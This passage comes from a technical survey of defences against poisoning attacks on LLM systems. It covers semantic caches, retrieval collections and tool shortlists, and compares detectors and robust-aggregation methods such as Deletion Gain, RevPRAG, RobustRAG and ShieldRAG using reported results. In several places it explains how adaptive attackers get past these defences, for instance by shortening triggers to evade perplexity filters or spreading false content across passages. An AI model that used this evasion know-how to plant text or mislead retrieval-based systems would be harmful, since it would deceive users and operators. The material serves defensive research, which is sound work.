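### Checking whether a hit is valid

A cache hit is valid if the stored reply fully answers the new query. The similarity scores of valid and invalid hits overlap because a small change in wording can change the right answer while barely moving the embedding. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of pausing a subscription and cancelling one.

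Zhang and colleagues recover some of the missing information from the text of the stored query. They assume that the language model would answer the plain question correctly, so the attacker has to add something to get a false reply. Removing that addition should make the stored query more similar to the victim's. Their first check, Deletion Gain, tries many shortened versions $s$ of the stored query and measures the largest improvement:

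$$\mathrm{DG}(k, q) = \max_s \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q))$$

For the death-date question, removing the false year raises the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996. This gain of 0.022 is above the test's limit of 0.0026, so the entry looks suspicious. For the question about John Adams's wife, every deletion lowers the similarity.

Polite phrases cause false alarms. Removing "Please tell me" from the question about the longest word gives a gain of 0.048, more than removing the false year does. A second check therefore tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored reply. It looks for deleted words that appear in the reply but not in the new query, and measures whether the deletion makes the stored query less similar to the reply. The cache rejects the reply about the death date because it repeats the false year, while the reply about the longest word passes.

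*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares replies instead. When a query matches a cached entry, a language model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh reply, and the cache reuses the stored reply only if its opening is similar. The table shows attack success rates from Zhang and colleagues' tests, with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid hits. For comparison, it includes a language-model judge that decides whether the stored entry may be reused for the new query.

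| Defence | False answer worked into question | Wu and colleagues' method | CacheAttack | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% | None |
| Higher threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% | None |
| Language-model judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 4.4 s |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 109 ms |
| Deletion Gain with reply check | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.02–0.12 ms |

LaCache did much better in its own tests, where at most 14% of entries made with Wu and colleagues' method got through. Those malicious replies included advertisements and refusals, which look different from a normal answer. Zhang and colleagues planted short factual errors, whose wording can closely resemble the correct reply. LaCache's formal guarantee doesn't cover such cases, because it applies only when the two replies differ substantially from the start. Liang and colleagues found that attackers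 succeeded 17% of the time when they asked for the correct answer first and the malicious content afterwards.

### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the embedding model's weights. In their hardest test, the attacker also knew the victim's exact question and used gradients to weaken the Deletion Gain signal. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%, but an attacker who can try many questions would still get some through.

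Another attacker knew the decision rule and its limits and received the Deletion Gain score after each attempt. The success rate fell from 26.2% to 2.5%. Scattering the malicious text through the question made it harder to detect, but the attack then failed even without a defence.

The defence can miss an attack if the stored key leaves out some of what the attacker wrote. For example, if a chat service uses only the last message as the key, the attacker could put the malicious instruction in an earlier message, which the defence wouldn't check.

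### What the check costs

The check is fast because the cache embeds all the shortened versions when it stores an entry. These embeddings take up 11–104 kilobytes per entry, compared with less than one kilobyte for the original embedding. In a replay of requests through GPTCache, the check reduced the share answered from the cache from 100% to 92.6%. It also wrongly rejected 6–13% of valid hits when the stored query contained a harmless instruction.

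On real chat prompts, it rejected 30.6% of all hits, but most of those were invalid. Checking validity can therefore be useful even without attackers. Xin and Abouelseoud trained a small model on each dataset to check borderline hits. This raised the hit rate by up to 6.9 percentage points at the same error rate, but without that training, the model made results worse on web searches.

### A separate cache for each user

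The simplest way to stop one user from poisoning another's replies is to reuse a cached reply only for the user whose query produced it. This works even against a perfect collision and doesn't require detecting the attack.

Giving each user a separate cache reduces the number of hits. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the same question once before the entry expires. A shared cache can answer 999 of them, while separate caches answer none. But if one person's agent repeats a request ten times, its own cache can answer nine of those requests. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that separation would undermine the purpose of caching but doesn't measure the loss, which probably varies a lot between applications.

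Operators could also limit cache sharing without ending it. A cache shared only within one company would keep out strangers, but not a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account. A public service could share replies to general questions and keep each user's tool calls separate, which would have prevented the unauthorised sale of shares.

Adding a secret string to every query before embedding it is a weaker alternative. In the original tests, it lowered CacheAttack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the threshold, they blocked all of CacheAttack's entries but only 61% of those made with Wu and colleagues' method.

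A separate cache for each user can't protect a user whose own queries contain the attacker's text. If an agent copies part of a malicious web page into a request, it may store the poisoned reply in its user's cache, much as an agent can poison its own long-term memory.

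## Detecting planted text before or during retrieval

Some defences, such as giving each user a separate cache or capping how many tools one publisher can place on a shortlist, work even if nobody recognises the attack. A shared document collection often needs text from strangers, so its operator has to look for planted text. Skill scanners look for malicious instructions and code, and RerouteGuard looks for triggers in queries. The detectors below mostly look for side effects of an attack on retrieval, such as unnatural wording or a vector that lies close to too many queries. An attacker who knows which side effect a detector measures can try to avoid it, and few of these detectors have been tested against such an attacker.

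### Unnatural text

A perplexity filter removes passages that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \right)^{-1/n}$$

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If the third token is instead an odd one with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is about 43.

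GASLITE's triggers read like strings of unrelated words, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a perplexity filter caught them. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so the filter discarded nothing genuine. They then adapted the attack in three ways:

- adding a penalty for high perplexity to the objective,
- choosing new tokens only from the 1% that GPT-2, a small language model, rated most likely, or
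- cutting the trigger from 100 tokens to 10.

All three versions kept most of their success against the embedding model E5 after filtering. The short trigger probably gets past the filter because perplexity is averaged over the whole passage. After a 30-token message, a 100-token trigger makes up 77% of the text, but a 10-token trigger makes up only 25%. The cut-off also helps the attacker, since a single garbled but genuine passage can set it very high. A stricter cut-off would catch more planted text but also reject some genuine passages.

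Planted text written by a language model can pass a perplexity filter without being adapted to it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites the original tests of PoisonedRAG, where perplexity had an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. The AUC is the probability that a random planted text has higher perplexity than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. PoisonedRAG's texts were usually more predictable than the genuine ones. A defender could flag unusually predictable text instead, but that would also flag genuine text written with AI, and an attacker could easily make the wording a little less predictable.

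Mohanty and colleagues built a filter for new documents that combines word overlap with two other signs of poisoning. They then attacked it by leaving out the copied question and giving each document a plausible title. The false claims stayed the same, but the suspicion score fell from 0.500 to 0.000 and all 500 planted documents passed. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help against PoisonedRAG either, because a language model writes each text separately and no two are identical.

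### Unusually long vectors

In retrieval models that score passages by dot product, longer vectors can score higher. A defender can filter out any passage whose vector is longer than the longest one from a genuine passage. This filter caught the passages produced by the unmodified GASLITE attack on Contriever-MS, so Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for vector length to the attack's objective.

This adaptation was much less successful, reaching the top ten for only 9.6% of queries after filtering. The simpler attacks that Ben-Tov and Sharif used for comparison reached it for about 0%. Success fell sharply once the penalty pushed the vector's length below about 2, which is near the upper end for genuine passages. The attacker can make a trigger more fluent and still aim it at the queries, but shortening the vector directly lowers the score. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that better tuning would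 recover some of the loss.

### Items that match too many queries

A hub should stand out if one runs enough queries and counts how often each item appears. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner that does this. In their tests, it

1. draws 10,000 test queries, half of them random stored items and half the centres of clusters of items,
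2. retrieves the top 20 items for each query and counts each item's appearances, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches,
3. compares each item's count with the median,
4. measures how evenly the item's appearances spread across different groups of queries, and
5. adds these and some smaller signals into one score, so that a person can review the highest-scoring items.

Step 3 uses a robust version of the usual z-score. If $h_i$ is the count for item $i$, then, up to a constant factor,

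$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mathrm{median}(h)}{\mathrm{MAD}(h)}$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. Suppose five items appear 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50 times. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the last item scores 48. With the mean (11.6) and standard deviation (19.2), it would score only 2.0, because the hub itself inflates both.

For step 4, let $p_j$ be the share of an item's appearances that come from query group $j$, out of $n$ groups. The spread is

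$$s = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j$$

It is 0 if all the appearances come from one group and 1 if they are spread evenly.

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. In both, nine of the hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top 20. In a collection of 5,005 finance texts, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores. The paper also states that reviewing the top 0.1% found every hub in the image collections, but this can't be right, because 0.1% is only about five items and each collection had ten hubs.

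Hubs in a real attack would probably be harder to detect. Habler and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, while an attacker has to find text that produces such a vector, and the text's vector is usually less central. They also built their hubs without using any knowledge of the detector, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Hubs limited to one topic

With 20 results per query and 5,000 items, the average item appears for 0.4% of queries. A hub that appears for half of all queries has 125 times the average rate. But if a hub appears for every query on one topic, and that topic makes up 1% of queries, its overall rate is only 1%, which a popular genuine item can easily match. Measuring spread doesn't help detect topic hubs, because they appear for one group of queries, just as ordinary items do. In these tests, the average spread was 0.92 for universal hubs and 0.06 for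 topic hubs.

Habler and colleagues put ten malicious topic hubs in a collection with 15 harmless universal ones. Harmless hubs took all ten of the highest scores, even though the detector's AUC was 0.995. When the researchers used only queries on the targeted topic, the detector found all ten malicious hubs. An operator who doesn't know the topic would have to scan every topic separately, and each scan would produce its own false alarms.

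In a general collection, one topic can be a tiny share of the queries. Each of the eight concepts that Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked appears in 116 to 494 of roughly 500,000 real search queries. A random sample of 10,000 queries would contain about two to ten on any one concept, so even a planted passage that ranked highly for every query on its concept would appear in very few of the sample's results.

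### Finding ten passages among millions

Reviewing the top 0.2% meant checking ten items in the image tests. In MS MARCO, with its 8.8 million passages, it means checking

$$8{,}800{,}000 \times 0.002 = 17{,}600$$

passages, perhaps to find the ten that GASLITE needs. Even if all ten are among them, the reviewer finds one per 1,760 passages. At a minute each, the work takes 293 hours.

More generally, if a fraction $\pi$ of items are planted, and a detector catches a fraction $t$ of them but also flags a fraction $f$ of genuine items, the share of its alerts that are correct is

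$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If ten of 8.8 million passages are planted and a detector catches 90% of them ($t = 0.9$), its false-positive rate $f$ must be about one in a million for half of its alerts to be correct. Few detectors have been tested on enough genuine text to establish a rate that low.

Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted text. Of these, 99.9% scored 5.0 or less and none scored above 10, while the hubs in the small collections scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have raised no false alarms in the million passages. That is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three per million, or 26 in the full collection, which someone could review in half an hour. But the researchers didn't plant any hubs in the million passages, so it is unclear whether a hub would still score above 10 there, and topic hubs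 probably wouldn't.

### Comparing the passages for one query

Checking only what the retriever returns avoids scanning the whole collection. *GuardRAG* (2026) relies on the fact that documents planted for the same question tend to resemble each other. In 896 of 900 cases, covering three attacks and three datasets, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. The defence retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by similarity and drops suspicious groups.

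The pattern is clearer when the attacker has planted more documents, and a single document, as in CorruptRAG, forms no group to detect. An attacker can also make each document less suspicious by spreading the misleading content across passages that look harmless individually. *InceptionRAG* (2026) does this with two documents among ten results. It got past two other statistical filters, AVFilter and FilterRAG, and might also weaken the groups that GuardRAG relies on.

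### Adding word matching to the search

Hybrid search combines embeddings with word matching, so a planted document has to do well on both. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, scores each document as

$$\text{score} = \alpha v + (1 - \alpha) b$$

where $v$ is its embedding similarity to the query and $b$ its BM25 word-matching score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query.

Suppose a planted document has $v = 1.0$ and $b = 0.2$, and a genuine one has $v = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$. With embeddings alone ($\alpha = 1$), the planted document ranks higher. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it scores 0.60 and ranks below the genuine one, which scores 0.85. If the attacker adds enough of the query's words to raise the planted document's $b$ to 0.9, its score rises to 0.95 and it ranks higher again.

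Thornton tested an attack that plants two documents, one that links harmless topics to the target query and one that gives harmful advice. The table shows how often both reached the top five.

| Collection | Attack optimised for | Embeddings only | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange, 67,941 documents | Embeddings | 38% | 0% |
| Wikipedia articles, sample of 2,000 | Embeddings | 100% | 100% |
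| Security Stack Exchange, sample of 2,000 | Embeddings and words | Not reported | 100% |

Hybrid search blocked all 50 attacks in the first row and none of the 25 in the second. The small Wikipedia sample explains only part of the difference, because embedding search also returned both documents in all nine tests of a pilot on 96,561 articles. Another reason is presumably that few encyclopedia articles closely match a query about bypassing a company's login system.

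Thornton nevertheless counts the Wikipedia attacks as failures because the planted documents appeared for over 90% of ordinary queries, and the definition of success requires fewer than 30%. Appearing so often makes the documents easier to notice, but if nobody is looking for them, it also makes them more damaging.

The same definition explains why the paper reports a success rate of only 20–44% for the adaptive attack in the last row, even though both documents were always retrieved. By this stricter measure, the attack worked best when word matching had the most weight, with 44% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 20% at $\alpha = 0.7$, so Thornton's advice to keep $\alpha$ at or below 0.5 doesn't fit these results well. The study didn't measure how hybrid search affects ordinary search quality.

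Some attackers don't need to adapt, because copying the question into a document already supplies the right words. *SilentRetrieval* reports that combining several defences, including hybrid search and reranking, substantially reduced its attack's success, but an adapted attack recovered part of the loss in a test with a reranker.

How well detectors perform also depends on the document collection. Thornton compared them by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of planted documents found) as $2PR/(P+R)$. A detector that looks for rare words had an F1 of 0.400 on Wikipedia but 0.010 on the security site, where words like "bypass" are common. The best detector, which compared how often a document appeared in results for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones, scored 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the security site. A filter that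 works on an encyclopedia may therefore be nearly useless on a company's technical documentation.

### Signs inside the answering model

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, look for signs of poisoning in the language model that answers the question. Their detector uses activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes text. For each question, it

1. records the activations for the last token of the prompt in every layer,
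2. turns them into a single vector with a small neural network of a type designed for images, and
3. finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label, "correct" or "poisoned".

Training uses sets of three examples, where $a$ and $p$ have the same label and $n$ has the other one. It minimises

$$L = \max\big(0, \; \mathrm{dist}(a, p) - \mathrm{dist}(a, n) + \text{margin}\big)$$

so that examples with the same label end up close together.

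Across three datasets and five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7.0% of correct ones. The paper describes the false-positive rate as close to 1%, but it was 6–7% for both Llama 2 models on HotpotQA. The detector did about as well when the attacker planted one text instead of five, and each check took about 0.002 seconds.

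When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is poisoned and the detector has a 98% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 answers, it correctly flags 98 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct. That may be acceptable if an alert just triggers a second search, but not if it blocks the answer.

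The method needs the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it unless the provider runs the check. Its training examples also include only correct answers based on accurate documents and false answers based on planted ones. A genuine document that contradicts what the model learned in training, such as a new version of a company policy, might produce activations that look like those from a planted document.

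Mohanty and colleagues point out that Tan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. An attacker with a copy of the answering model could try to write text that produces the false answer while keeping the model's activations normal-looking.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If planted text gets through, the operator can still try to find and remove it afterwards. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method that needs only query access to the model. The method logs the exact prompt behind every answer. When an answer is flagged as wrong, it hides parts of that prompt and runs the model again to see whether the error goes away.

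In one example, the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted one says that the capital is Sydney. RAGCharacter first hides the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the error persists, it

1. hides up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one that matters most,
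2. does the same with up to five sentences in that passage,
3. tests up to 12 shorter phrases, and
4. repeatedly halves the best one to find the shortest text responsible.

If the model still gives a bad answer, the search can run twice more.

Cui and Liu used character-level F1 to measure how closely the text their method marked matched the planted text. For example, if the method marks 25 characters, including all 20 planted ones, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. The table shows averages over six language models.

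| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised for the retriever | 0.903 | 0.795 |
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 0.883 | 0.810 |
| AbvDecoding (fluent text) | 0.874 | 0.752 |
| GASLITE | 0.860 | 0.694 |

Existing methods that flag whole passages scored only 0.03–0.34, which is unsurprising because most of a flagged passage may be harmless. Cui and Liu adapted two of these methods to mark shorter spans, which raised their scores to 0.28–0.82 on the four open models.

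The test suits RAGCharacter because it includes only cases where the model's answer matched a false answer in the retrieved text, and the method starts by searching for that answer. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may favour attacks that state the false answer outright. The search would have much less to match if a document only made the model hedge, or if a false claim were spread over several passages. Cui and Liu leave attackers who adapt to the method for future work, and they didn't check whether the error returns when the system searches the cleaned collection again.

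Tran and colleagues describe tracing methods as still largely diagnostic rather than preventive. RAGCharacter can't start until a user or a monitoring system flags an answer, and users may never report one that is merely vague.

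## Limiting the influence of planted text after retrieval

Another family of defences is meant to limit how far planted passages can change the answer after retrieval, without having to recognise them, as a detector must. An ordinary RAG system has no such limit, so a single planted passage can make the language model treat the others as unreliable, as CorruptRAG's does.

### A vote among passages

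Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, presented the first defence of this kind with a provable guarantee. Their system, RobustRAG, answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. It then combines the answers. Counting identical answers would work badly, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different. RobustRAG therefore votes on keywords:

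1. The model answers from each passage alone, or says that it doesn't know.
2. The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each one at most once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least $\mu$ answers.
4. The model answers the question again from those keywords, without seeing any passages.

The threshold is

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer, and the operator chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

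Suppose an employee asks which city will host the company's next conference. Of the ten retrieved passages, five give the answer Lisbon, two outdated ones give Porto, one doesn't answer the question, and two planted ones give Madrid. Nine passages produced an answer, so with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ the threshold is 3.6, and only Lisbon, with five passages, passes. Repeating "Madrid" a hundred times in one passage wouldn't help the attacker, because each passage counts only once toward each word.

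The paper's default settings for short answers, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$, wouldn't be strict enough here. The threshold would be 1.8, so all three cities would pass and the model would have to choose among them. Those defaults suit the main tests, which use one planted passage among ten. A stricter threshold blocks more planted words but also discards correct ones that few passages mention.

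### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the answer to one question, whatever the attacker writes in up to $k'$ planted passages. It holds even if the attacker knows the question, the models and the defence. The attacker can choose from infinitely many passages, but only a few sets of keywords can come out of the vote, and the certification procedure checks every set.

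In the conference example, Lisbon has five votes and always passes. Madrid can get at most two, which is never enough. The attacker can change only whether Porto passes, which it would with four votes if both planted passages supported it. The final prompt therefore contains either Lisbon alone or Lisbon and Porto. If the model answers Lisbon in both cases, the question is certified against two planted passages.

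This reasoning holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of planted passages. Otherwise the attacker can introduce a word that appears in no genuine passage. The paper's pseudocode for computing certificates considers only words from genuine passages and doesn't check this condition, so anyone implementing it should add the check.

Computing a certificate also requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. Developers can therefore use certificates to measure a system's robustness on test questions, but users can't use them to check whether a particular answer is safe.

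For longer answers, a second version of RobustRAG runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the resulting probabilities for each possible next token. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the genuine passages give the leading token a total of 6.5 and the runner-up 1.0, two planted passages can't change which token ranks first.

The table shows the keyword vote's results with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Each dataset had 100 questions, and each question had ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage.

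| | RealtimeQA (recent news) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 71% | 61% |
| Certified accuracy | 38% | 26% |
| Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | 72% | 64% |
| PoisonedRAG's success rate, no defence | 80% | 37% |
| PoisonedRAG's success rate, RobustRAG | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy against the best possible one-passage attack on the Natural Questions sample must lie between 26%, the proved lower bound, and 64%, the accuracy measured against one attack. That gap is wide, and a better attack or a tighter proof could narrow it. Certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell as the number of planted passages grew, and reached zero at five out of ten.

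RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage. A bigger drawback is that separate answers can't combine facts from different passages. In *ShieldRAG*'s tests without an attack (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), RobustRAG answered 46% of HotpotQA's multi-step questions correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary RAG.

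### Contradictions and source rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a separate answer from each passage, but uses these answers only to decide which passages to trust. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the full text of that group to the language model. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

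In the conference example, the five Lisbon passages form the largest group. The model can read them in full, so it keeps details that a list of keywords would lose. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained a prompt injection. Natural Questions scores are percentage accuracy, and a judge model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Test | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
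|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Natural Questions, planted text ranked first | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Natural Questions, planted text ranked tenth | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, planted text ranked first | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, planted text ranked tenth | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

When there is no attack, ReliabilityRAG recovers nearly all the quality that RobustRAG loses. The gain is largest for biographies, where a list of keywords leaves out most of what a good answer would include.

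Its guarantee depends on the model that looks for contradictions. If that model made no mistakes, the largest group would contain all the genuine passages and no planted ones whenever fewer than half were planted. When the model can make mistakes, the theorem covers attacks on at most a fifth of the passages, and shows only that the chance of selecting a planted one shrinks as the number of passages grows.

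The rate at which the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers must also be below $1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of genuine passages. The limit is 6.25% for eight passages and 1.25% for 40. The model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on an adversarial one, so it may well not meet this limit. Genuine passages sometimes do contradict each other, like the ones that name Lisbon and Porto.

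Checking every possible group takes milliseconds for up to 20 passages but becomes impractical for 50. For larger sets, the program draws 20 random pairs of passages, generates an answer from each pair, and checks the 20 answers for contradictions. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it.

Shen and colleagues report that this version still performed reasonably well when 20 of the 50 passages (40%) were planted. But the planted passages had the lowest ranks, so by the formula they account for only 3.7% of the draws.

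Trusting high ranks makes much less sense for a plain embedding retriever than for web search, because the attacker is optimising the rank. It is reasonable in web search because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation.

### Geometric agreement

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compare passages by their effect on a separate embedding model. The program records the model's internal state for the question alone and for the question with each passage, and takes the difference. It subtracts the average difference, which mostly reflects the shared topic, to get a vector $z_i$ for each passage. It then finds the geometric median:

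$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

A few outliers move this point much less than they move an average, as with an ordinary median. The program scores each passage by its distance from $c$ and from its nearest neighbours, and passes on at most half of them (rounded up).

Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted passage if fewer than half are planted, the genuine vectors are close together, and the planted ones are far enough from them. The last two conditions are hard to meet. The vectors $z_i$ sum to zero, so with one planted passage among ten, the theorem requires the planted vector to be over 11 times as long as the largest distance between any two genuine vectors. An operator can't check whether this holds without already knowing which passage is planted.

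The measured results are therefore better evidence. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B when one of the ten passages is a PoisonedRAG text. TrustRAG is an earlier defence that removes suspicious clusters of passages, then compares the rest with information the language model generates without retrieval.

| Defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, accuracy / ASR | MS MARCO, no attack | MS MARCO, accuracy / ASR |
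|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 56% / 38% | 86% | 60% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% / 6% | 79% | 80% / 6% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% / 9% | 89% | 89% / 8% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% / 3% | 72% | 71% / 5% |

RAGSentinel has the lowest attack success rates, but TrustRAG's accuracy under attack is 12 to 18 percentage points higher, so an operator might reasonably prefer TrustRAG. RAGSentinel is fast, though, taking about one second per question, compared with about three seconds for RobustRAG and half a second without a defence.

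Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the algorithm. This knowledge raised the success rate only slightly, from 8% to 11% in one case. These attackers couldn't query the defence's embedding model, but the default, BGE-M3, is public, so a real attacker could download it and test passages against it.

### Keeping passages apart inside the model

When a language model reads several passages, its attention mechanism lets each token draw on all earlier tokens, including those in other passages. A planted passage can therefore change how the model represents the genuine ones after it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) blocks attention between passages, but still lets tokens in the question and the answer draw on all of them.

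This needs no extra model calls, but it gives no guarantee, because the answer still depends directly on the planted passage. The table shows results for Llama-8B on 1,000 Natural Questions queries.

| Planted / retrieved | Standard attention, accuracy / ASR | Sparse attention, accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% / 41% | 37% / 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 35% / 36% | 37% / 10% |
| 2 of 10 | 27% / 47% | 28% / 24% |
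| 2 of 5 | 25% / 52% | 23% / 39% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% / 55% | 20% / 43% |

With three planted passages, the attack success rate fell by 12 points but accuracy didn't improve, presumably because the model replaced the attacker's wrong answer with another wrong answer. Adding RAGDefender, a filter that looks for similar passages, cut the attack success rate to 14% and raised accuracy to 34%. With RAGDefender alone, the attack success rate was higher, at 20%, but so was accuracy, at 38%.

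Sparse attention can make answers worse when there is no attack. On HotpotQA questions, when Llama was given only the relevant documents, its accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. Training it with sparse attention on 1,000 examples raised accuracy to 92%, but Dekel and colleagues compared this with a standard model that hadn't received the extra training. The method also requires control over the model's attention, so customers who rent a closed model can't use it.

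### Searching again for each candidate answer

ShieldRAG, published in November 2026, is designed for attackers who mix several kinds of planted text. For each question, it

1. discards passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question,
2. gets a candidate answer from each remaining passage,
3. searches again with a new query for each candidate, leaving out the passages that produced the candidates,
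4. has the language model remove unsupported claims from the new passages, and
5. combines the remaining evidence with what the model says it already knows.

Wei and colleagues planted one to five texts per question, using attacks chosen at random from PoisonedRAG, SentAttack and One Shot Dominance, which adds false signs of authority. The retriever returned five passages. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Natural Questions queries.

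| Planted per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% / 22% | 50% / 15% | 78% / 3% | 84% / 3% |
| 3 | 47% / 41% | 39% / 40% | 76% / 7% | 85% / 5% |
| 5 | 30% / 64% | 29% / 58% | 68% / 13% | 77% / 5% |

The model's accuracy without any documents was 81%, so with five planted texts ShieldRAG did no better than a system that ignored the collection. The same was roughly true on HotpotQA (57% with ShieldRAG, 56% without documents) and MS MARCO (80% and 82%). Removing the step that prompts the model for its own knowledge lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 77% to 68% and raised the attack success rate from 5% to 14%. ShieldRAG would probably be weaker on questions about a company's private travel policy, because the model has no prior knowledge of it.

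The second search can also return planted text. With five planted texts, it returned at least one for 58% of the Natural Questions queries. On HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the limits on shared words and could make ten rewrites per question raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 27%. ShieldRAG has no certificate, makes about nine model calls per question, and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long to run as ordinary RAG.

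### When planted passages are the majority

If seven of the ten passages in the conference example named Madrid and three named Lisbon, RobustRAG would keep Madrid and discard Lisbon. The final prompt would then omit the correct answer, Lisbon, which an undefended model would have received.

Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG with five texts planted per question and five passages retrieved. Using Mistral-Nemo-12B, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 95% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 91% without a defence. RAGSentinel also failed in its own tests as planted texts approached half of the ten passages. With four or more planted, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

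Some filters fail in the same way. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested one that looks for unusual gaps between the retrieval scores of the top passages. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With five, it caught none of 96, because when nearly all the results are planted, there is no unusual gap between their scores.

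An attacker may be able to win the vote with fewer than half of the retrieved passages, because passages that don't answer the question don't count as votes. Most of the questions that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked would have at most two genuine votes, so two or three planted texts could be enough. Retrieving more passages helps only if the collection contains more genuine evidence. An operator could also count one vote per publisher instead of one per passage, which would make a majority harder to get, although attackers can open extra accounts.

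### Can an agent choose a tool by vote?

Voting on facts works because independent sources tend to repeat the truth. Tool descriptions don't corroborate each other like this. A weather tool's description describes only that tool, so it provides no evidence about whether another tool is genuine. If the agent judges separately whether each tool can do the job, it may approve a planted tool along with five genuine ones.

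Suppose the agent instead draws many random groups of five from a shortlist of ten, picks a tool from each group, and uses the tool picked most often. A planted tool with the most appealing description wins every group it appears in, which is half of them. The best genuine tool wins only when it is present and the planted one is absent, or about 28% of the time. The vote therefore selects the planted tool, even though the attacker controls only one of the ten. No voting rule can help if an attack like ToolFlood has filled the shortlist with planted tools.

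For simple lookups, an agent could call several tools and compare their results instead of trusting one tool. Three weather services, for example, should roughly agree. But a malicious tool can do damage as soon as the agent calls it, even if the agent then ignores its result. This approach also fails for actions the agent should take only once, such as sending a payment or an email.

RobustRAG's lower bounds cover anything an attacker could write in the permitted number of passages, but its certificate doesn't carry over to tool selection. ToolCert provides lower bounds for tools, but they cover only simulated attacks.

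### What attack success rates hide

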